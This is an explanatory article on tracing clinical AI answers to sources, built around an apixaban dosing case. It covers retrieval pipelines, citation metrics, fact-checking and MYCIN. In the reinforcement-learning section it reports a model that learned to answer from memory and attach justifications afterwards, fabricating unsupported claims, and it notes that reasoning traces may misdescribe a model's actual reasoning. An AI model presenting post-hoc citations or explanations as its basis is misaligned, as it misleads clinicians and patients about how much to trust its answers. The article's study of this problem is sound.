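# Traceable sources and inspectable reasoning in clinical AI

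## What it means to trace a clinical answer to its source

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations for patient care. For decades it mostly meant drug-interaction alerts and searchable reference works. More recently, clinicians have begun typing questions in ordinary language and getting answers from a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Some tools rely only on what the model learned in training, while others look up documents first and attach references to the answer. Many in medicine hold that an answer is fit for clinical use only if the clinician can trace it to a source and read that source. Others hold that a tool's measured performance matters more than its references.

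### One dose, answered twice

A 76-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Her doctor wants to start apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that makes blood clot less readily), and needs to choose a dose. She risks a stroke if the dose is too low and bleeding if it is too high. She weighs 68 kg. Her blood creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, is 2.3 mg/dL (203 µmol/L). Ireland's health service, the HSE, tells prescribers in *Apixaban Dosing Information* to estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which for a woman is (140 − age) × weight × 1.04 ÷ creatinine in µmol/L. Her result is about 22 mL/min, which is severe impairment.

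Suppose a model answers from its training alone and gives no source. It recommends the full dose, 5 mg twice daily, because the patient meets only one of the three criteria for the lower dose.

Now suppose a second tool gives the same dose and attaches a passage from the US *2023 Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Joglar et al., 2024). For a clearance of 15 to 30 mL/min, the dosing table in the passage lists apixaban at 5 or 2.5 mg twice daily, with the lower dose for patients who have at least two of three features: creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more, age of 80 or more, and weight of 60 kg or less. She has only the raised creatinine, so her dose according to the table is 5 mg twice daily.

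The advice is the same with or without the source passage. Given only the answer, the doctor can accept it, ignore it, or start her own search. If she also has the passage, she can check the arithmetic against the criteria, see how old the guidance is, and read a footnote under the table that matters a good deal for this patient.

### Why the weights hold no pointer to a document

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or word fragment (a "token"), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Each document slightly changes many weights that many other documents also change, so no part of the finished model corresponds to a particular source, such as the dosing table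 in the 2023 guideline.

Parametric memory is the information a model can reproduce from its weights alone. For apixaban, the training text may well have included American and European labels, superseded guidelines, textbooks and forum posts, and the weights blend them all. If the doctor asks a model relying on this memory for its source, it produces a reference as it produces any other text, by generating likely tokens. The reference may be real or may only look like those in medical papers.

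Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as often "oblivious to the source(s)" of what they learned. They trained a model to associate an identifier with the knowledge in each document, and then to cite the right identifier on request. The method worked, but they tested it on synthetic data, and developers have to build it into training from the start.

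Another approach searches the model's training data after it has answered, without changing the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexes the complete training data of an open model, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes a finished answer, finds the longest stretches that occur word for word in the data, keeps the rarer ones, and displays the documents that contain them, all in about four and a half seconds on average. The method requires access to all of the training data, which commercial developers often keep private. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not read the matches as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. A sentence can appear in a document that had no particular influence on the model, and the document can be wrong.

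Exact matching can also miss a source when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because each changed name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share. The study did not test medical prose, but a model that paraphrases a dosing rule would presumably cause the same problem.

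### What retrieval changes

In retrieval-augmented generation ("retrieval" for short), software searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and gives the passages it finds to the model along with the question, before the model writes its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method under this name, listed two open problems with models that store all their knowledge in their parameters, which were giving provenance for their output and updating what they know. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, including its author, date and version. Retrieval helps with both problems, because a passage in the corpus can keep its title and date, and an editor can replace a guideline that has changed without retraining the model.

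When a model answers from a retrieved passage, its weights still shape every sentence. The model may follow the passage, misread it, or override it with something from training. The passage may also be the wrong one. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports an early experiment in which retrieval corrected a GPT-3 model's wrong answer on 17% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 10%. The top document contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped and 14% of those where it did harm. The model is long obsolete and the percentages are a poor guide to current tools, but a retrieved passage can still displace a correct answer as well as an incorrect one.

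### Citation, traceability, explainability and faithfulness

Discussions of clinical AI often run these four together, and a tool can have one without the others.

A citation is just a reference attached to an answer, so six references at the foot of a page count as six citations even if nobody can tell which sentence each one belongs to.

A clinical answer is traceable if a reader can follow each claim in it to an identifiable source and inspect that source. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual paper about health information for the public, Peng and Feng (2026) argue that a list of sources is not enough. They want each consequential claim linked to its support, along with the date, the type of study, the population, how the system produced the answer, and any later corrections. They also distinguish a route that technically exists, such as a link to a paywalled article, from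 one that the intended reader can follow with reasonable effort. Nobody has yet validated their framework as a whole, and they wrote it with patients in mind, but the distinctions also apply to doctors who have only a few minutes between appointments.

Explainability is the degree to which a person can be given an understandable account of why a system produced an output. A tool might report that it kept the full dose because only one of three criteria applied. This explanation is helpful, but it does not cite a source for the criteria. Many current models also write out a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. The trace looks like an explanation, but it may not describe what actually happened inside the model.

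A stated reason or citation is faithful if it reflects what caused the answer, rather than merely fitting it. A tool might produce "5 mg" from parametric memory and only then search for a guideline that agrees. The guideline is real, supports the dose, and is available for the doctor to read, but it played no part in producing the answer. One way to test for this would be to replace the passage with a version that gives 2.5 mg and see whether the answer changes.

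Whether an answer came from its cited source may not matter much for the current patient, since the doctor has verified the dose, but it matters for the next one. If the tool added the citation after producing the answer, its advice may not change when a guideline in the corpus is revised, and the few good answers the doctor has checked are weaker evidence than she thinks that the rest are reliable.

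### Does it exist, does it support the claim, is it adequate?

Peng and Feng propose three questions about any cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the statement it is cited for, and whether it is adequate for the person and decision at hand. In their view, ordinary citations often show only whether the source exists, and not always reliably.

The apixaban passage exists, and anyone can look it up. It also supports the claim, but checking that takes slightly more work because the doctor has to find the right column and apply the criteria to her patient.

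Whether the source adequately supports the answer is less clear. According to the footnote under the table, ARISTOTLE, the large trial that compared apixaban with warfarin, excluded patients with a creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL or a clearance below 25 mL/min. This woman would have been excluded because her clearance is 22. Joglar and colleagues call anticoagulation with warfarin or "labeled doses" of the newer drugs "reasonable" at her stage of kidney disease, which is a weaker endorsement than "recommended". They separately grade the evidence as B-NR, meaning moderate-quality evidence from studies that did not randomise patients, and describe it as largely observational. An evidence grade rates how much confidence a body of medical evidence deserves. GRADE, the best-known grading system, runs from high to very low. The doctor needs the evidence grade as well as the dose, so an answer should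 include both.

"Labeled doses" also refers the reader to another document, and the American and European labels differ. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, applies the same two-out-of-three rule and has no separate adjustment for a clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min in atrial fibrillation, so she gets 5 mg. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Product Characteristics*, patients in that range should receive 2.5 mg twice daily. A doctor in Boston and a doctor in Berlin could each cite an official document that fully supports the dose, and one would prescribe twice as much as the other.

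Going back to the studies does not settle the question. The American College of Cardiology's *Apixaban Dosing in Patients With AF and Severe CKD* (2023) summarises an observational study in which patients on 5 mg had 1.6 times the bleeding risk of those on 2.5 mg, with no difference in stroke or death, which favours Berlin. But in *Standard- Versus Reduced-Dose Apixaban and Vitamin K Antagonists*, Sapapsap, Aree and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies with 65,976 patients, some on dialysis, and found no significant difference between the doses in stroke or major bleeding. They found lower mortality on 5 mg in their main analysis, but not when they pooled only the direct comparisons of the two doses. They rated the certainty of the evidence as generally low and think the best dose is still uncertain.

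A tool that cites either label therefore passes the tests of existence and support but leaves out an ongoing disagreement. The three tests also require different kinds of checking. A program can confirm that a document exists. A careful reader can judge support by comparing the claim with the passage, without meeting the patient. Adequacy depends on the patient's age, kidney function, preferences and country, and on what else has been published, and no citation format will supply all of that information.

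Another risk is automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. Peng and Feng suggest, as a possibility rather than a finding, that when checking is laborious, the sight of citations may act as a "stopping cue" that makes readers feel the checking has already been done.

### The tools, and what people disagree about

Four kinds of product illustrate the range in use:

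- OpenEvidence is a question-answering service for clinicians that draws on the medical literature and attaches references to its answers.
- UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, answers from UpToDate, a reference work that physicians write and edit.
- ClinicalKey AI, from the publisher Elsevier, retrieves passages from the company's books and journals and from other medical sources, and lets the user see which paragraph it drew on.
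- General-purpose models with web search, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can look things up on the open web, where a guideline and a clinic's marketing page may both turn up.

Users do not always know which kind of system they are using. In TechTarget's *Investigating how GenAI can support clinical decision-making*, Elsevier's Rhett Alden recalls that clinicians assumed the company had trained a language model on its own content, when it had instead built a retrieval system around one. Only the retrieval system gives users a source paragraph to inspect.

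Some people want inspectable sources because the prescribing doctor is responsible for the dose. A fluent model's wrong answers read like its right ones, so she needs a way to tell them apart that doesn't depend on the model's tone. Others put tested performance first and point out that medicine has long relied on trials to justify using drugs whose mechanism nobody understood. They care more about how often a tool is right, and what happens to patients when doctors use it, than about how many references it gives. Still others would match the requirements to the stakes. Peng and Feng, for instance, propose light requirements for general definitions. Where an answer could change a patient's medication, they propose much heavier ones, including verified current guidance and human review or direct referral.

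Much of this disagreement is about facts. If cited documents often fail to support the sentences that cite them, visible references may reassure doctors without protecting patients. If retrieval makes answers more accurate, it is useful even to readers who never open a link. If a reasoning trace does not reflect how the model reached its answer, reading it is a poor substitute for checking the source. The argument from responsibility depends heavily on clinicians opening the references and reading them, which they may or may not do.

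## How a system builds an answer from retrieved documents

Before the doctor types her apixaban question, the retrieval tool's developers have chosen its documents, and software has cut them into passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers. The software then finds the passages that best match her question, ranks them again with a slower, more careful method, and gives the top few to the model, which writes the answer. The system adds citations during the writing or afterwards, and some systems then check them. Any of these steps can introduce an error, and nobody can later work out which one did without a record of each step.

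### Choosing and splitting the documents

The tool can only cite what its corpus contains. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) used a small corpus of guidelines on prostate and breast cancer. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) used about 12,000 guidelines and US drug labels, a database of drugs and medical concepts, and more than 36 million abstracts from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers.

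The system needs to store each document's version and whether it has been corrected or retracted. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording this separately from the version of the software that extracted the text, because either can change without the other. If a log entry reads only "apixaban label", a reader can't tell whether the tool had the April 2025 revision.

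Search works on short passages, so software cuts each document into chunks. Vladika and colleagues used chunks of 512 tokens and let neighbouring chunks share 100 tokens, so that a sentence at a boundary usually appears whole in at least one of them. Cutting by length can still separate text that belongs together. In the 2023 atrial fibrillation guideline, a footnote under the dosing table states that the main apixaban trial excluded patients with kidney function as poor as this woman's. If the software cuts between the table and the footnote, the model may receive the dose without the caveat.

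Two small tests suggest that where documents are split affects what a system retrieves. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* compared four ways of splitting documents on 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery and held everything else constant. The best method, which split the text where the meaning shifted, found 88% of the relevant material, although half of what it retrieved was irrelevant. Splitting by length did worst. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, splitting a textbook by meaning retrieved the right evidence for all ten test questions, while splitting by length did so for eight. Splitting by length also filled the index with clipped phrases and bits of page header.

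The system should store each chunk with its exact location. *Quantitative Evidence Mining* recommends recording the section, sentence and character span for prose, and the row, column and headings above them for a table. In the apixaban example, a "5" can't support a claim about the dose without its row and column.

### Matching passages to the question

An embedding model converts a piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The software converts the question in the same way and compares its vector q with the vector d of each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

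cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that only direction counts. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If q is (1, 2), a passage at (2, 4) points the same way and scores 1, while a passage at (2, 1) scores 4/5, or 0.8. Vladika and colleagues kept the seven highest-scoring chunks because they found this gave enough information without too much noise.

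Cosine similarity is good for finding passages on the same topic but poor for detecting whether they agree. "Apixaban reduced strokes" and "apixaban did not reduce strokes" have nearly the same words and may have nearly the same vector. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, found this problem while preparing for a contest at TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. Entrants had to find papers that contradict a given sentence as well as papers that support it. The team measured performance by taking one divided by the rank of the first correct result and averaging across searches. On their development data, an elaborate vector method scored 0.023 at finding contradictions, about the same as a system whose first correct result always came 43rd. A system built on BM25, a decades-old formula that scores passages by the words they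 share with the question and gives rare words more weight, scored 0.75.

Newer tools also decide where to search. In *DEEPMED Search*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that breaks a question into parts and sends each part to PubMed, the open web or a local database of medical relationships. They have not yet tested it with clinicians. Such a system makes more decisions, so it has more to log. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) describes an eye-care tool that saves all its decisions in one file, including how it split the question, how it reworded each part, which pages it found and which it threw out. The tool also shows the user an image of the guideline page.

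According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the retrieval log should list the chunks the search returned, their source documents and similarity scores, and the access filter applied (the rule that decides which documents this user may see). The log should also include the text of each chunk. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that a live search can return different papers each time, so rerunning the query a month later may not recover the text the model was given.

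### Re-ranking the shortlist

Comparing vectors is fast because the software computes the passage vectors in advance. The drawback is that it reduces each passage to one list of numbers before anyone has asked a question. A re-ranker, often a model called a cross-encoder, takes the question and one passage together and scores how well they fit. This is more accurate but far too slow for millions of documents, so the re-ranker runs only on a shortlist. Sahoo and colleagues used BM25 to pick 1,000 abstracts and then MedCPT, a model trained on 255 million clicks by PubMed users, to choose ten of them.

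The system should log the order of the passages before and after re-ranking, along with the re-ranker's version. If the right guideline came third in the search and twelfth after re-ranking, and the model received only the top ten passages, the log shows that the re-ranker caused the omission.

### Writing the answer

The software then fills a prompt template with the question, the chosen passages and some instructions, and the model writes the answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists four things that shape the response and must therefore be recorded: the prompt, the retrieved context, the template and the model's configuration.

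A system needs to keep every passage the model receives, not only those its answer cites. As *ProvenAI* (2026) notes, when a model receives ten passages and cites two, the other eight may still have influenced its answer. If one of those eight was an outdated drug label that led to a bad dose, a reviewer who sees only the two cited passages can't find the cause.

Some systems shorten the passages first to save space, which can introduce another error. Suppose the software shortens the apixaban table to "give 2.5 mg if creatinine is raised" and drops the condition that two criteria must apply. The model's answer would match the shortened text but contradict the guideline. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this "attribution laundering". The remedy is to store the original beside the shortened version and check claims against the original.

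Large cloud providers sell tools that return source links with retrieved text. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered cryptographic proof of what was in the corpus. Someone could alter a log from these tools without leaving a trace, and the model generates the citations in it, which nobody has independently verified.

### Citation precision and recall

Judging whether the citations are any good takes two numbers, because there are two ways to fail:

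- Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations
- Citation recall = claims with a supporting citation ÷ all claims

Suppose a tool answers the apixaban question with eight claims and seven citations. Five of the citations each support a different claim. The other two are attached to claims that their documents do not support, and the eighth claim has no citation. Precision is 5/7, or 71%, and recall is 5/8, or 63%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 67%.

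Precision doesn't account for missing citations. If the tool deleted all its citations except one good one, precision would rise to 100% even though seven of the eight claims would have no citation. If the tool instead added three irrelevant papers to each of the five supported claims, recall would stay at 5/8, but the doctor would have to search 22 references for the five that matter. Both measures also count all claims equally, so a missing citation for the dose counts the same as one for the definition of atrial fibrillation.

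Citation recall and precision don't measure whether the answer is right. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) added retrieval to Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to answer yes-or-no biomedical questions. Correct answers rose from 71% to 83%, but when the researchers then used the same search tool to find citations for each sentence, citation recall fell from 59% to 49% and precision from 53% to 43%. *MedCite* explains that a document can support a false or irrelevant statement just as well as a useful one.

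### Citing while writing, or afterwards

A system can add citations by telling the model to insert source numbers as it writes, or by searching for a source for each sentence after the model finishes. Wang and colleagues got poor results when they asked models to cite from memory, without any search. Two smaller models produced wrong, invented or badly formed references. GPT-4o's references were well formed, but all dated from before 2018.

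Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four general datasets. On one dataset, where the task is to give evidence for short factual claims, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the reference citations. Citing afterwards scored about 75% on both measures. They recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, though their human raters still found citations that were invented or came from outside the collection in 37% of those answers, compared with 41% for citing while writing.

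MedCite does both, in several passes:

1. The system retrieves documents for the question.
2. The model writes the answer from them and cites them as it goes.
3. The system searches again, this time for each finished statement, and the model selects which of the new documents to attach.
4. The system merges both sets of citations and removes duplicates.

With GPT-4o on BioASQ, a standard set of biomedical questions, recall and precision were both in the fifties when the model cited while writing, 80% and 81% when it cited afterwards, and 85% and 84% with MedCite's combination. The comparison slightly favors MedCite, because the version that cited afterwards answered without retrieving anything first. Skipping retrieval also made its answers less accurate, with 88% correct against 93% for MedCite. But with Llama-3-8B on a second question set, PubMedQA, citing afterwards had better precision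 than the combination, 72% to 68%.

The second search also needs a different kind of search engine, one that matches keywords. For a sentence about the peptide chlorotoxin, vector search returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin, which was no use as a citation. In a test with Llama-3-8B, keyword search followed by re-ranking gave 78% recall and 80% precision, compared with 66% and 67% for vector search alone, and almost all of the gain came from the keyword search.

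A source found after a sentence was finished cannot have informed it, so the record should show which pass added each citation. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by extracting claims from papers first. It keeps the PubMed number, year, journal and study design with each claim, and drops any recommendation it cannot link to a claim and a paper.

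### Checking the answer claim by claim

Even a well-cited answer can contain a wrong sentence. Vladika and colleagues built a checker for this, which they call atomic fact-checking. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that someone could verify by itself, such as "trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes an answer from retrieved guideline passages.
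2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, the system retrieves seven fresh passages, and the model marks the fact true or false against them.
4. The model rewrites each false fact and tests it again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

Step 3 requires a new search because the passages retrieved for the question may not cover every detail of the reply. The checker also treats the doctor's question as a source. Otherwise, it would mark "the patient is 76" as false because no guideline mentions the patient.

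Medical experts assessed the results with GPT-4o on 215 questions in four sets:

| Question set | Questions | Answers improved | Answers made worse | Wrong facts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the method | 50 | 20% | 8% | 78% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| Real tumour-board cases | 40 | 50% | 7.5% | 46% |
| Neurology | 65 | 7.7% | 3% | 52% |

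The checker improved far more answers than it worsened, and it helped most with real cases that hospital specialists had discussed at tumour-board meetings, where no guideline passage gives the answer directly. However, it missed about half of the wrong facts outside the set used for tuning. The paper's headline figure of 80% of hallucinations detected comes from a different model, MedGemma, on the tuning set. GPT-4o detected 50%, 38%, 25% and 0% of hallucinations across the four sets. These percentages are based on very few cases, since hallucinations made up at most 2% of the facts. The 50% improvement on tumour-board cases is also less reliable than it appears, because one medically trained scientist rated them under supervision, while four blinded physicians rated the second set.

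Self-refine, a simpler method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft without looking anything up, sometimes did better than fact-checking. On an automated benchmark, it raised GPT-4o's score by more than fact-checking did, but the two methods tied on recent Gemini models, and fact-checking did clearly better on two smaller ones. Unlike self-refine, fact-checking gives the doctor a source passage for every fact. The system's first choice of passage was right 75% of the time, and the right passage was among its top three 92% of the time. Fact-checking uses about ten times as many tokens as the first answer alone. For a later audit, the system has to keep each fact's original wording, the passages it was checked against, the verdict and the rewrite.

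### Training a model to stay within its sources

Developers can try to train the model not to make unsupported claims, instead of repairing its answers afterwards. Chen and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Their model generates its own search queries, then writes a list of cited claims and a final answer.

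They first trained the model with a score that depended only on the final answer. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the fabrication rate also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. They count a claim as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its citations supports it, so a fabricated claim can still be true. The model had learned to answer from knowledge stored in its parameters and add the justification afterwards.

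In one case, a man had diabetes and a past heart attack, and the model trained this way correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It added, without a citation, that drugs of empagliflozin's type had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial actually found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths alone. A doctor who believed the claim would still choose the right drug, but would expect it to reduce major cardiovascular events by nearly three times as much as the trial showed.

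Their remedy changes the score. A second program estimates, from 0 to 1, how well each claim follows from its own citations. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support score is the average. If even one claim falls short, the support score is −0.5. The total is then:

score = (1 if the answer is correct and every claim passes, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × support score + two smaller terms

The smaller terms reward relevant searches and penalise long strings of them, since a model could otherwise keep retrieving documents until one happened to fit. Without these terms, a correct answer earns 1.45 if its claims average 0.9, but −0.25 if one claim is unsupported. A wrong answer with well-supported claims earns 0.45, so training rewards it more than a correct answer with one unsupported claim. Despite this, accuracy did not suffer. It ended at 75.1%, and fabrication fell to 4.7%. GPT-4o, with the same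 search tools, answered 84.3% of questions correctly but fabricated 8.8% of its claims.

Because another AI model, GPT-5.5, did the counting, Chen and colleagues had two physicians check 300 cited claims. The sample deliberately included extra suspect claims, and the physicians found much the same gap, 29.9% versus 5.2%.

The team also swapped the retrieved passages for passages that belonged to other questions, which is close to the test for a faithful citation suggested earlier for the apixaban answer. The model trained only on answers lost 5 points of accuracy and the model trained on support lost 17, so the second model was relying on its documents. This also made it less accurate when the passages were irrelevant, with 58.5% of questions right against 69.4% for the model trained only on answers. Chen and colleagues note that their score rewards claims that match the evidence but cannot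 guarantee that the evidence caused the answer.

### Why scores from different studies rarely compare

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of medical retrieval. Only 47 tested the search step separately and only 12 tested whether citations were correct, while 116 did not check whether the evidence supported the answers. When a study measures only the final answer, nobody can tell whether an improvement came from better retrieval or a better prompt.

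Studies that check citations often use the same word for different things. Wang and colleagues use "recall" to mean whether a claim's citations, taken together, fully support it. Saxena and colleagues use it to mean the share of a dataset's reference citations that the system found, so a system loses marks for citing an equally good paper outside the list. Chen and colleagues require at least one citation to support the claim by itself. A claim about apixaban that needs the guideline for one half and the label for the other would pass Wang's test but count as fabricated under Chen's. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes another rule, under which assessors look only at the first document cited for each sentence and can give credit for partial support.

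"Faithfulness" is a similarly confusing term. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it to mean that the passages support the answer, even if the model didn't use them to produce it. The same model wrote and graded the answers, which the paper acknowledges is circular.

The loosest measure comes from the Coalition for Health AI, a US group that develops guidance on medical AI. Its demonstration notebook, *Clinical CDS Citation Accuracy Evaluation* (Kejriwal, 2025), defines "citation accuracy" by whether an answer has a citation and whether its web links lead to approved sites. A PubMed ID passes if it has the right number of digits. The invented apixaban answer could score 100%, even though two of its seven citations are bad.

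Results also depend on who or what judges whether a source supports a claim. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement among their medical experts was 0.83 on whether a claim had full support and 0.66 on single citations. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was about 0.41 on both, and some models built for medical text scored lower. Model judges have improved since, and the GPT-5.5 judge that Chen and colleagues used reached 0.82 against physicians on the task in their study. It was stricter than the physicians about small inferences. In one example, a label advised against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30, and it was cited for the claim that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. The two physicians accepted 82% of such borderline cases, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

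## The case for requiring inspectable sources

Doctors already wanted medical software to show the basis for its answers in the 1970s. People give several reasons for wanting the same from today's tools. Some of these reasons require only a list of documents, some require a passage that supports each claim, and some hold only if the source actually influenced the answer. Several also depend on a clinician reading the source.

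### MYCIN and its rules

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its knowledge was mostly if-then rules that the team drew from medical experts. Under Rule 9, for example, a bacterium that is round and gram-negative (a result on a standard laboratory stain) is probably *Neisseria*, a conclusion with a weight of 0.8.

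MYCIN put questions to the doctor, who could type WHY before answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session. One question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints rule 37, starting with the parts it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY brings up the rule that needs this result. HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor types HOW about the gram stain, the program prints "You said so", with the number of the question she had answered.

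The program could do this because it recorded each goal it pursued, the rules it tried and why any rule failed. It displayed the actual rule it had run, so the explanation was guaranteed to match its reasoning.

The feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, describes a first version that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that doctors would find an English translation useful. The retrospective also credits a 1973 essay by Gorry, whose group at MIT had built a program for diagnosing kidney failure. Gorry argued that such a program must lay out its steps and facts so that an expert can correct them.

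In 1980, Teach and Shortliffe of the Stanford group asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands of a computer program from −2 to +2, and reported the results in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. The demand that a program be able to explain its advice ranked first, at 1.42, and the demand that it never make an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth, at −0.45. More than half of these doctors had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 41% of the others who received the questionnaire returned it. The doctors also never had to choose between a program that explains itself and one that is right more often, so the survey is weak evidence that doctors would give up accuracy for explanations.

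MYCIN could display the rules behind an answer, but the retrospective acknowledges that it lacked "support knowledge", meaning the reasons why a rule's conclusion follows from its premises. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that the rules were compressed versions of deeper models of disease, and that only those models could justify them. Clancey, who worked on the explanations, once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. MYCIN's explanations were faithful to how it reached an answer, but a doctor who followed one all the way back would have arrived at the opinions of a few colleagues rather than published evidence. A modern tool that writes an answer and then finds a guideline to match provides a traceable source, but not a faithful account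 of how it reached the answer.

When developers moved from hand-written rules to models trained on data, doctors lost both the display of the rules behind an answer and a way to correct them. A doctor who thought rule 37 was wrong could point to it, and a programmer could rewrite it without changing the others. A language model has no such rule to rewrite, and if a doctor asks why it gave an answer, it generates new text instead of printing a record of how it reached that answer. But doctors gained software that handles ordinary language and subjects for which nobody has written rules.

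### Authority comes from the studies

The modern case for requiring inspectable sources usually starts with evidence-based medicine, a movement that took shape in the 1990s. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) trace the demand for sources to a 1996 paper by Sackett and colleagues, who argued that treatment decisions should combine a clinician's own expertise with the best external evidence. On this view, a recommendation's authority comes from the studies behind it, so a recommended dose with no supporting studies is only an opinion, whether it comes from a professor or a model.

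This matters more with language models because their tone is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. A model can use equally confident wording for a dose based on a large randomised trial and one based on a few observational studies. The dose for the 76-year-old with atrial fibrillation and failing kidneys is based on a few observational studies, which her doctor can learn from the guideline but not from the words "5 mg twice daily". Alu and Oluwadare would therefore store a GRADE rating beside the provenance of every item in the corpus.

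Readers need to know how good the study behind each claim is, so a bare list of references is not enough. Whether the model consulted the study hardly matters here, because a good trial justifies a dose either way. The tool itself also needs good evidence, and sceptics can fairly ask for trials of it.

### Replacing a document and editing a model

Medical advice goes out of date. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews all the available studies on a clinical question, updates many of its reviews, and research has found that 20% to 30% of updated reviews change their conclusions. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed. One was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. A 2011 review found too little evidence to tell, and a 2019 review found a possible small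 benefit. The models answered from memory, and 32% to 41% of their answers, depending on the model, matched the outdated verdict. The likely cause is that old reviews have had longer to spread across the web, so training data contains more mentions of them. This probably affects newer models too, although the rates themselves are old, since the newest model tested came out in January 2025.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions written from successive versions of the same guidelines. GPT-5 picked the current recommendation 71% of the time and the superseded one 15%. Across models, accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff,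 and that a model's stated cutoff can be wrong. A doctor who receives an answer without a source therefore has no good way to tell how old the advice is.

In a small experiment on hepatitis B, GPT-4's treatment recommendations matched a new guideline more often when the model was given the text. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes five invented patients for whom the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. The researchers queried GPT-4 a few days after the new guideline came out, so it could not have been in the model's training data. Seven physicians judged the answers. Agreement with the new guideline was 51% without the text and 91% with it.

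The alternative is to change the model. "Knowledge editing" methods alter selected weights or add a small component to change a model's answer to a particular question. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested six such methods on medical exam questions that three small models had got wrong. Nearly every method fixed fewer than half of the answers, although earlier papers had reported success rates above 90% on general facts. Many of the edited models also got questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly.

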